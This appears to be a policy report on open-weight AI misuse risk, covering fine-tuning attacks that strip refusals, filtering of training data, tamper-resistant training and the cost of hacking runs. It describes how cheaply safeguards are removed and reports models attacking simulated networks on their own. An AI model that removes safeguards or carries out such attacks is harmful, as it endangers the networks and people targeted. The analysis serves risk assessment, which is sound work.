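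OpenAI's other argument for the release was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. If that is right, withholding gpt-oss would have protected hardly anyone. But every developer can use this argument in turn. DeepSeek's model was the main comparison at first, and Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study. After adding them, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level through small steps, so they want developers to also consider a model's absolute capability.

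### What the tests say about novices

OpenAI defines the High level by what novices could achieve, but the study tested only models. A novice has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and do the physical work, which the benchmarks don't measure. OpenAI adds that gpt-oss accepts only text, so it can't process a photograph of a failed experiment.

Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the biology data for the training also took more expertise than a novice has, and they treat their result as an upper estimate of the help a novice could get. A novice working alone would face this limit, but someone else could do the training and publish the altered weights, as happened when GLM-5.3's refusals were removed. The novice would then need only enough hardware to run them.

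High test scores are a poor guide to practical results. Human experts average 22 per cent on SecureBio's virology test, according to Wallace and colleagues. Muse Glimmer, which runs on a gaming card, scored 37 per cent on a test of the same name that may have had different questions. A beginner using Muse Glimmer might still be unable to do a virologist's work, because much of that work is manual skill.

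A direct test would compare what beginners achieve with a model to what other beginners achieve with only ordinary internet searches. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a study from the same year called *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks*. "In silico" means that the tasks are done on a computer. Such a study can show whether a model helps beginners find correct answers, but not whether they could carry out the work in a laboratory, where a failed step may set them back by weeks.

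The closest evidence for hacking among the cases so far is Anthropic's browser attack with GLM-5.3, but a researcher supervised it. A novice might achieve much less with the same model.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats a large cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI as yet to happen, and makes nine predictions about how the first one may occur. Large terrorist attacks of these kinds were rare before AI, so the absence of one involving AI is weak evidence of how much help current models could give.

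### Stronger models since 2025

The general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back are smaller in newer open-weight models. In 2026 the British and US government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated multi-step network attack. According to TechInformed, the average attempt by GLM-5.2 got as far as step 11, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the leading US models 28.5. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly protected company network on its own, once someone had given it a target and a way in. In 2025 even o3 failed on all the simulated networks OpenAI used, but those networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable.

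Attackers may not need to remove refusals from some of these models either. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Long tasks are still difficult for open-weight models. Amazon (2026) compared its new model Ergo with others on software tasks. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 71.2. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 44.9, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 13.1. An attacker who started from one of these open-weight models would have a much better base than gpt-oss, but would still have to make up for this weakness in a long attack.

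It is unclear whether anyone has repeated OpenAI's full experiment on a model from 2026. Anthropic removed refusals from GLM-5.3 but did not try to add skills. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model met the company's thresholds for release and had extra safety training because its weights would be open. The announcement doesn't mention any attempt to train the model for misuse, though it encourages developers to train it further for their own purposes. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, seven times as many as gpt-oss, and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each.

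Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, releases its models in stages. According to its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could use and fine-tune the model through the company's own service from 5 November, and the weights were to follow a week later, after outside experts had finished their safety tests. The delay leaves time to withhold the weights if the tests go badly. To catch skills that an attacker could add later, the testers would have to train the model as well as question it.

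The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) argues that developers should treat tests like OpenAI's as necessary before every open-weight release. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that researchers don't yet have a rigorous way to estimate how badly a model could behave after realistic tampering. Even a good test would only help a developer decide whether to publish the weights. Publishing a capable model safely would require safeguards that survive further training, and the framework finds that current ones typically fail.

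## Leaving dangerous material out of training: Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Refusals are easy to remove because they only hide knowledge that is still in the weights. If a developer instead filters hazardous documents out of the training data, the model never learns what they contain. Someone who downloads that model and wants to add the knowledge has to collect the missing material and pay to train the model on it.

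### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well leaving dangerous material out of training works for biology. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data and the others on filtered versions. By the 6 × N × D formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/300 of the estimate for GLM-5.2.

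The filter has two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, which was about 92 per cent of them.
2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, read the rest and removed those it rated as probably hazardous.

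The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, including a lot of harmless biology. Their weak filter used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens.

Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. The compute the classifier needs depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained, so the share would be smaller for a larger model. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5.2, it would be about 0.14 per cent.

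The researchers measured the models' knowledge of hazardous biology with WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Meta later gave Muse Glimmer. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that hides the options from the model. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers found no drop in scores on tests of other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

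Deep Ignorance then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects, in up to 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models resisted this throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added in post-training had failed within several hundred steps.

That is a large improvement, though the standard was low. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $70 at the rental price assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect data to be the main obstacle, since WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. An attacker would need only the documents, but dangerous ones may be harder to obtain than WMDP's harmless substitutes.

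The models were also small and had no training as assistants. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need more extensive filtering. It also cites gpt-oss, where removing about half of some biology data made little difference. A fact that appears in many documents will still be in the data after such a cut, so a filter probably has to remove nearly everything on a subject to work.

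### Hazardous text supplied while the model runs

Filtered models lack certain facts, but they can still use those facts when the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract came before the question. Someone who has the hazardous text can therefore put it in the prompt, without any fine-tuning.

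O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the text with a search tool could also read it directly, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so when a model can compare many papers and apply them to a particular problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepts a million tokens at once, enough for perhaps a hundred scientific papers.

The same property is useful for hosted models, because a provider could filter the training data and give trusted biologists access to a separate database of the removed material.

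### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI has used filtering on a far larger model, to limit hacking skill rather than knowledge of biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

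Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
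| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57 points over Kimi K3. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The test may understate the effect, because the unfiltered model was already near the maximum score. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the chance of success on a single attempt would fall from 54 to 43 per cent, which would make little difference to an attacker who can keep trying.

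AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as wanting not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a weaker goal than making the model harmless. Maier reports that Moonshot compared the model with closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot's argument, like OpenAI's for releasing gpt-oss, therefore depends on what other models are available. By Moonshot's figures, the cuts made a difference on that measure, because the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model and the released one does not.

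Chinese developers may soon have a legal reason to leave dangerous material out of training. According to AsiaOne, a week before the release China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Timing may be one reason for the small effect. The cuts Maier describes cover mid-training and reinforcement learning, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably still has whatever Kimi K3 learned about security from ordinary web pages in pre-training.

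A more basic reason is that hacking depends on few specialized facts. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the program does with an input the programmer didn't expect, and revise its attempts until one succeeds. Any developer who wants a good programming model trains all of these skills. The same training corrects the general mistakes that held gpt-oss back at hacking. Reinforcement learning also lets a model discover methods by trial and error, including methods that appear in no document and so can't be filtered out.

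O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from *propensities*, which are tendencies such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests. Developers can filter out precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training data. Filtering seems to do little against propensities, which don't depend on precise knowledge. Other researchers found that some models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Hacking fits neither category well, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because the skills used in attack and defence overlap so closely.

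Kimi K3 may have been an accidental experiment in leaving dangerous material out of training. It was good at programming but far behind the best US models at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If Fable's safeguards blocked requests for exploits, those outputs would have contained few exploits. On that account, missing data held back K3's hacking skill. But the effect didn't last, since K3.1 Pro reached 81 per cent on Moonshot's test even after the company had removed the security data.

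### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Filtering can also fail in biology when the missing material resembles what the model has learned. Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA that predicts the next letter of a genetic sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. *The time window before biological AI spreads* puts Evo 2's training data at about 9 trillion letters, from all domains of life. Evo 2's developers left out the viruses that can infect human cells, which made the model perform worse on human viruses.

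*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined whether fine-tuning could undo this, using the version with 7 billion parameters. Less than one chip-hour of training on some of the missing viruses made the model's predictions for their close relatives about as good as its predictions for harmless DNA. Predictions for more distant relatives improved much less or not at all, even with longer training. On a separate prediction task, about 29 chip-hours brought the model's performance close to that of one whose developers had not filtered out viruses.

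Wei and colleagues found some useful information in Evo 2's internal calculations before any fine-tuning, so training on other organisms had apparently taught the model something about viruses. They stress that the recovered ability was modest and doesn't amount to a real-world threat, and that they tested only one model.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether fine-tuning defeats such filtering. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes from both studies that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them when the data are public and the weights are open.

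Two differences help explain why the Deep Ignorance models resisted retraining better than Evo 2. First, suitable virus sequences are already in public databases, whereas good text for the language models takes expert work to assemble. Second, related viruses have much in common, so learning about some helps with others, whereas a fact about one laboratory method often doesn't help with another. As in the hacking case, Evo 2 can therefore infer part of the missing material from what remains.

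### Training the weights to resist alteration

Some researchers try to protect a model that has already learned the hazardous material. In *tamper-resistant training*, the developer trains the model so that later fine-tuning fails to bring out the unwanted ability. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make little progress. The paper reported that these safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. According to O'Brien and colleagues, later tests found that TAR resisted attacks poorly and damaged the model's writing and unrelated skills.

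Another method, *circuit breaking*, changes how the model represents hazardous text. Each layer of a model represents text as a long list of numbers. Circuit breaking trains the model to produce very different numbers for hazardous text than it did before, so that later layers can't use the hazardous content, while keeping the numbers for harmless text the same.

O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering and found that each covers a weakness of the other. A model with circuit breaking failed to answer hazardous questions even when the prompt included the relevant abstract. But fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which a user could do without meaning any harm, quickly undid the protection. Filtered models kept their protection under the same training. Combining the two methods helped against several attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both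 fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text in the prompt.

The researchers also tried teaching models false facts about biological threats. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still made the models familiar with the subject.

Claims about such defences have often been too optimistic. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard attacks for testing them, notes that developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best ones last only several hundred. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that attempts to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge have tended to hide it rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. The *International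 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how well these techniques work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

### The cost of relearning

Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only make it expensive. The number of steps is a poor measure of that expense, because a step can involve a little text or a lot. A better measure is a ratio:

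relearning ratio = compute needed to restore the capability ÷ compute used to train the model

For attacks that fine-tune the whole model, the 6 × N in the training formula cancels, so the ratio of attack compute to training compute is the tokens in the attack divided by the tokens in training. For the Deep Ignorance attack, this is 305 million ÷ 550 billion, or about 0.055 per cent. For Evo 2, 29 chip-hours at the useful rate assumed earlier come to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Even if the smaller version was trained on only a quarter of the 9 trillion letters, its training took nearly 10^23 FLOP.

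| Protection | Attack compute as a share of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's refusals | 0.05% | almost all removed |
| Evo 2, viruses left out | under 0.05% | ability partly restored |
| Deep Ignorance, biology text left out | 0.055% | knowledge not restored |

With about the same relative amount of compute, an attacker could remove a model's refusals but could not restore knowledge that had been thoroughly filtered out of its training data. The last figure is only a lower limit on the ratio, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attack before it succeeded.

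The strong filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, which suggests a rough upper limit on the compute needed to teach the model the missing material. Training the finished model on all the removed documents would take about 9 per cent of the original compute, assuming that they were of average length and that a finished model learns as readily as a new one. Most of them were harmless, so training on a better selection would take less compute.

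The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the aim as making removal of the safeguard take resources comparable to full retraining. Filtering out a single subject is unlikely to achieve this. About 1,100 chips could pre-train GLM-5.2 in half a year; 9 per cent of that number is about 100 chips, and 0.055 per cent is less than one. The attacker would still need suitable text and the skill to train on it, and for biology these may be harder to get than the chips.

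## Reasoning models: when running a model becomes the larger cost

Running a model has so far seemed to take little compute compared with training it. A job of 100 million tokens takes GLM-5.2 about a millionth of its pre-training compute. But if a dangerous task takes thousands of times as many tokens, someone with a copy of the weights and one server can't finish it in a practical time, so control over chips would still matter after the weights had spread.

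### How extra running compute improves results

The simplest form of inference scaling is longer reasoning, in which the model tries several approaches and backtracks to correct errors. Using 30 times as many tokens takes about 30 times as much compute. Researchers call longer reasoning *serial* scaling because each step depends on the ones before it. An agent's work over hundreds of steps is also serial.

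*Parallel* scaling means running the model many times on the same problem and keeping the best result. Brown (2025), in an Oxford thesis, found that each tenfold increase in attempts often adds about the same amount to the share of problems a model solves at least once. The pattern held over a ten-thousandfold range of attempts. Where a program could check the answers, many attempts by Llama-8B, a small open-weight model, beat a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o on every task in the study. Without such a program, someone has to find the right answer among the wrong ones.

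A team of agents combines the two forms. Several copies of a model work on different parts of a problem at the same time and exchange results, so a developer can use far more chips than with one line of reasoning.

How much extra tokens help depends heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with far more tokens than most testers allow. On FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. In a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

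Repeated attempts also help more when a model learns whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, they raised scores by 25 points with this feedback but only 9 without it. Attackers get such feedback when they test an exploit.

### The exchange rate between training and running

A developer can improve results by training a model more or by running it longer, so each kind of compute can partly replace the other. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how much of one is needed to replace a given amount of the other, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* draws on their work.

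| Case | Extra running compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| One typical technique | 10 to 100× | about 10× |
| AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote many candidate programs | about 30× | 10× |
| Tasks with a cheap automatic check, where failures cost little | up to 1,000,000× | 1,000× |

Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to belong in the last row, but they named hacking as a possible one.

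Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the typical rate against newer models. To score 70 per cent on the science test GPQA Diamond, the best models with about 10^25 FLOP of training needed 111,300 tokens for the test. Those with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two token counts give 1.2.)

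The extra compute is less than 14-fold, because a model with less training is usually smaller and needs fewer operations per token. Suppose the larger model has 100 billion active parameters and the smaller one 32 billion. By the 2 × N formula, one test then takes:

- larger model: 2 × 10^11 × 111,300 ≈ 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP
- smaller model: 2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^6) ≈ 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP

The smaller model takes 9 × 10^24 fewer FLOP to train but 8 × 10^16 more for each run of the test. Its total compute stays lower until about 110 million runs. A company with hundreds of millions of users should therefore train the larger model, while a group that needs one result should train the smaller one and run it longer. Inference scaling thus lowers the minimum hardware such a group needs for training.

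This substitution has limits. In every period of Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off as token use rose, and models with more training scored higher at any token budget. The data come mostly from science and mathematics tests and leave out repeated attempts with the answers checked, so they can't show whether the much better rate in the last row of the table still holds.

### If the extra compute goes into use

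Toby Ord argues that the effect on stolen or published weights depends on where developers use the extra running compute. If they stop enlarging their training runs and instead use, say, a hundred times more compute on each customer task, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks.

Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but has to pay the same high cost for every task. For a thief who wants to run the model on a large scale, this is most of the total cost. The weights alone are therefore worth less, and so are downloaded ones. Ord first set this out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), with a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude:

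effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra running compute

By this rule, a model with 10^24 FLOP of training and 10,000 times the usual running compute performs like one trained with about 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Ord adds that many methods stop helping long before that point. But he notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model on a puzzle test.

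In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) later weakened the claim about theft, writing that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights, with one exception. A thief who wants only a few results, such as information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon, doesn't have to run the model at scale. They can use a very large amount of compute on each question, so more models become good enough for the purpose. High running costs therefore protect far better against a thief who wants to compete with the developer than against one who wants a single weapon.

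Ord also points out that chips usually have to be in one place to train a model, but not to run it. Governments that watch only the largest data centres would miss more of the computing that matters.

### If the extra compute goes into training

In Ord's second case, developers use the extra running compute to make training data. The process has four steps:

1. The developer runs the current model with far more compute than a customer would pay for, using long reasoning, many attempts or a search through possible answers.
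2. A program or another model checks the results, and the developer keeps the best ones.
3. The developer trains a model on those results until it can produce similar answers with much less reasoning.
4. The new model takes the place of the old one, and the process starts again.

The developer needs the compute for long reasoning only once, before release. The skill is then in the weights, so anyone who steals or downloads them gets the improved capability and can run it with little compute.

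AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows that this can work. Its neural network estimated which moves in a position were good and who was likely to win. A search program called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the two together played much better than the network alone. DeepMind had the combined program play 25,000 games against itself, trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

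After 40 days, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. The weights had therefore absorbed much of what first required search, but not all of it. By the standard Elo formula, the 2,130-point difference means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

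Language models are harder to improve this way, because few tasks have a measure of success as clear as winning a game. Ord lists other possible obstacles: the gains may stop early, each round may need a larger model, or the engineering may take years. In October 2025 he noted that no laboratory had visibly succeeded with the full cycle.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Much of the evidence from 2025 supports Ord's first case. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was based on. He first measured how much better the new model was when both used the same number of tokens, then how much it gained by reasoning for longer.

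| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Training mainly taught this model to make good use of longer reasoning, and users paid for that reasoning on every question. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and it shows what a new capability costs when it first appears. Someone who plans to misuse a model can wait, so the cost a year later also matters.

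Later evidence on that point favours Ord's second case. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in reply to Ord that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls quickly. To solve about 27 per cent of FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The price fell by only about two-thirds because the newer model cost more per token. Epoch AI attributes such savings partly to training small models on the written reasoning of large ones, as DeepSeek did with R1, but warns that the resulting models seem less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest.

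Newer models continue the trend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. In hacking, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token.

GLM-5.3 fits the second case even more closely. Its reinforcement learning used a lot of running compute, and everyone who downloaded the model got the resulting hacking skill. Running compute used in training can therefore produce a dangerous skill that is easy to copy, even though Z.ai hasn't described a full cycle like AlphaGo Zero's.

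More compute doesn't guarantee a large improvement in performance. Ord cites xAI's Grok 4, which had about 10^26 FLOP of post-training without one. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers increasingly train small models on a lot of data, so producing synthetic reasoning takes little compute. He can't tell from public data whether they repeat the cycle.

Total token use can also rise because models take on larger tasks, which has little to do with Ord's argument. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares the cost of a model's work with what a person would charge for the same job. If a model uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, the ratio between the two costs stays the same. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but its graphs illustrate the idea with invented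 data.

A new capability often needs a lot of running compute at first, and developers then train much of that capability into later models. This need for compute can delay the capability's spread to small machines, but is unlikely to prevent it for long.

### The UK AI Security Institute's study of hacking costs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published prices that help test Ord's argument about stolen and downloaded weights. It compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

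The first part had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. They ranged from tasks for people with no security background to ones for specialists with more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

The second part was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

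| Model | Short tasks | Network attack | Price of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | equal to Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | equal to Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | equal to Opus 4.5, 5 months older | below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | – | – | about $85 |

The delay of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, each open model still matched the same closed model when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

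At these prices, the cost of running a model protects almost nobody from a single attack. The thief in Ord's argument would pay $46 for a GLM-5.2 run. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other companies, so it may have paid different amounts.

Private hardware would also be enough. If the model generates 0.7 to 2.4 per cent of the tokens, as in the LARK test, eight H200-class chips could in theory produce its output for a 100-million-token run in 18 minutes to an hour. Reading the input and waiting for tools would take longer. SlavikF's home machine, which generates four tokens per second, would need two to seven days for the output alone.

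More tokens improve results, but with diminishing returns. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. AISI reports that runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. In another AISI study, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated networks by up to 59 per cent and required no particular skill from the operator. Ten further doublings would raise the price of a GLM-5.2 run from $46 to about $47,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

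A larger budget may not get GLM-5.2 further, though. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of the network attack, then stalled with tokens left. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts help least on tasks where a model has to build on its earlier actions.

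Kimi K3, a model with better weights, overcame the obstacle within weeks. TechInformed reports that it completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it access to the network. Ten attempts would cost $850 even at the price of the Opus runs. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April, about three months before Kimi K3 came out.

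The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company may be much harder to attack. AISI has since built a more secure network called Zero Energy, which has no planned attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. So far, the only models known to solve Zero Energy are closed, and AISI tested them with their hacking safeguards off.

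### Work that needs thousands of agents

Some achievements have needed far more running compute. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents ran for a combined total of about 880,000 hours, or a century.

The memory figures for GLM-5.2 give a rough idea of the hardware this takes. An eight-chip H200 server has about 370 GB left after loading the 8-bit weights. If each agent holds a text of 100,000 tokens, which takes 4.7 GB, the server can run about 80 agents. Ten thousand agents would need about 125 servers, or 1,000 chips. OpenAI's model may well be larger and need more. Even 1,000 chips is almost as many as it would take to pre-train GLM-5.2 in half a year, so at this scale the minimum hardware for running a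 model can approach the minimum for training it.

Someone with one server could do the same work, but it would take about 15 months instead of four days. The delay matters to an attacker if defenders are looking for the same flaws, but it matters less for a weapon design that stays useful however long it takes to produce.

People can copy and reuse some outputs, such as a finished exploit, without running the model again, so one modest run can lead to widespread harm. A search that took a thousand chips might produce an attack program that runs on an ordinary laptop.

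Other harms require the model to keep running. An attacker who wants to break into 10,000 networks, for example, has to explore each one. At $46 per attempt, 10,000 attempts would cost $460,000. If each attempt took a day and one server could handle 80 at once, that server would need about four months. Limits on access to chips could slow such a campaign considerably, but would do little to stop someone who needs only one exploit.

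Caparelli Piochi warns in *The Inference Gap* that the total compute used to run agents can far exceed the compute used to train the model. For GLM-5.2, running compute would equal training compute after about 85 trillion tokens, or 850,000 runs of the size AISI used. At $46 each, those runs would cost about $39 million. A large company or a government could pay for that, but a single attack doesn't require that many runs.

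Even when running a model is cheap, attackers face other obstacles. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, gives the example of a Firefox exploit that someone found with GLM-5.3. The attacker still has to put it on a website and wait for people with a vulnerable browser to visit. Lambert still thinks the warnings about open-weight models were exaggerated, but after a wave of serious software flaws in October 2026, he writes that he is "nervous" about that view.

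## Models that keep learning after release

The estimates so far assume that a model's weights stop changing when its developer releases it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says this is still true of the most capable models, so a user who corrects a chatbot doesn't change its weights. If the weights kept changing, some of the chips that run a model would also be training it, and safety tests done at release would describe an older version.

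### Four kinds of learning in use

| Kind of learning | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory | text stored outside the model | until someone deletes it | ChatGPT's memory |
| Weight updates during one task | some of the weights | usually until the task ends | Nvidia's TTT-E2E |
| Periodic retraining on users' data | the weights all users share | permanently | Cursor's Tab |
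| Training that the model designs | the weights | permanently | SEAL |

Note-taking is the most widely used method. ChatGPT saves details about its users, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback, as Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*. The software stores the notes as text and adds relevant ones to later prompts. This uses no training compute, but a model with good notes on earlier attempts may do better than it did in a test without them. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that better note-taking will become a useful form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough.

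A model can also change its weights while it works on a single task. S&P Global (2026) describes TTT-E2E, a research method from Nvidia in which the model trains itself to predict the next token of the text it is reading. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen and changes only a small memory module, which updates its weights when something unexpected appears in the text.

### Cursor: retraining on users' reactions

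The company Cursor makes a program for writing code with AI. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how Cursor retrains the model several times a day:

1. Cursor gives users the current version, which handles over 400 million requests a day.
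2. The software records whether users accept each suggestion and converts their reactions into rewards.
3. A training step makes suggestions with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely.
4. Cursor releases the new version and collects reactions to it.

One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model handles 25 to 33 million requests on average.

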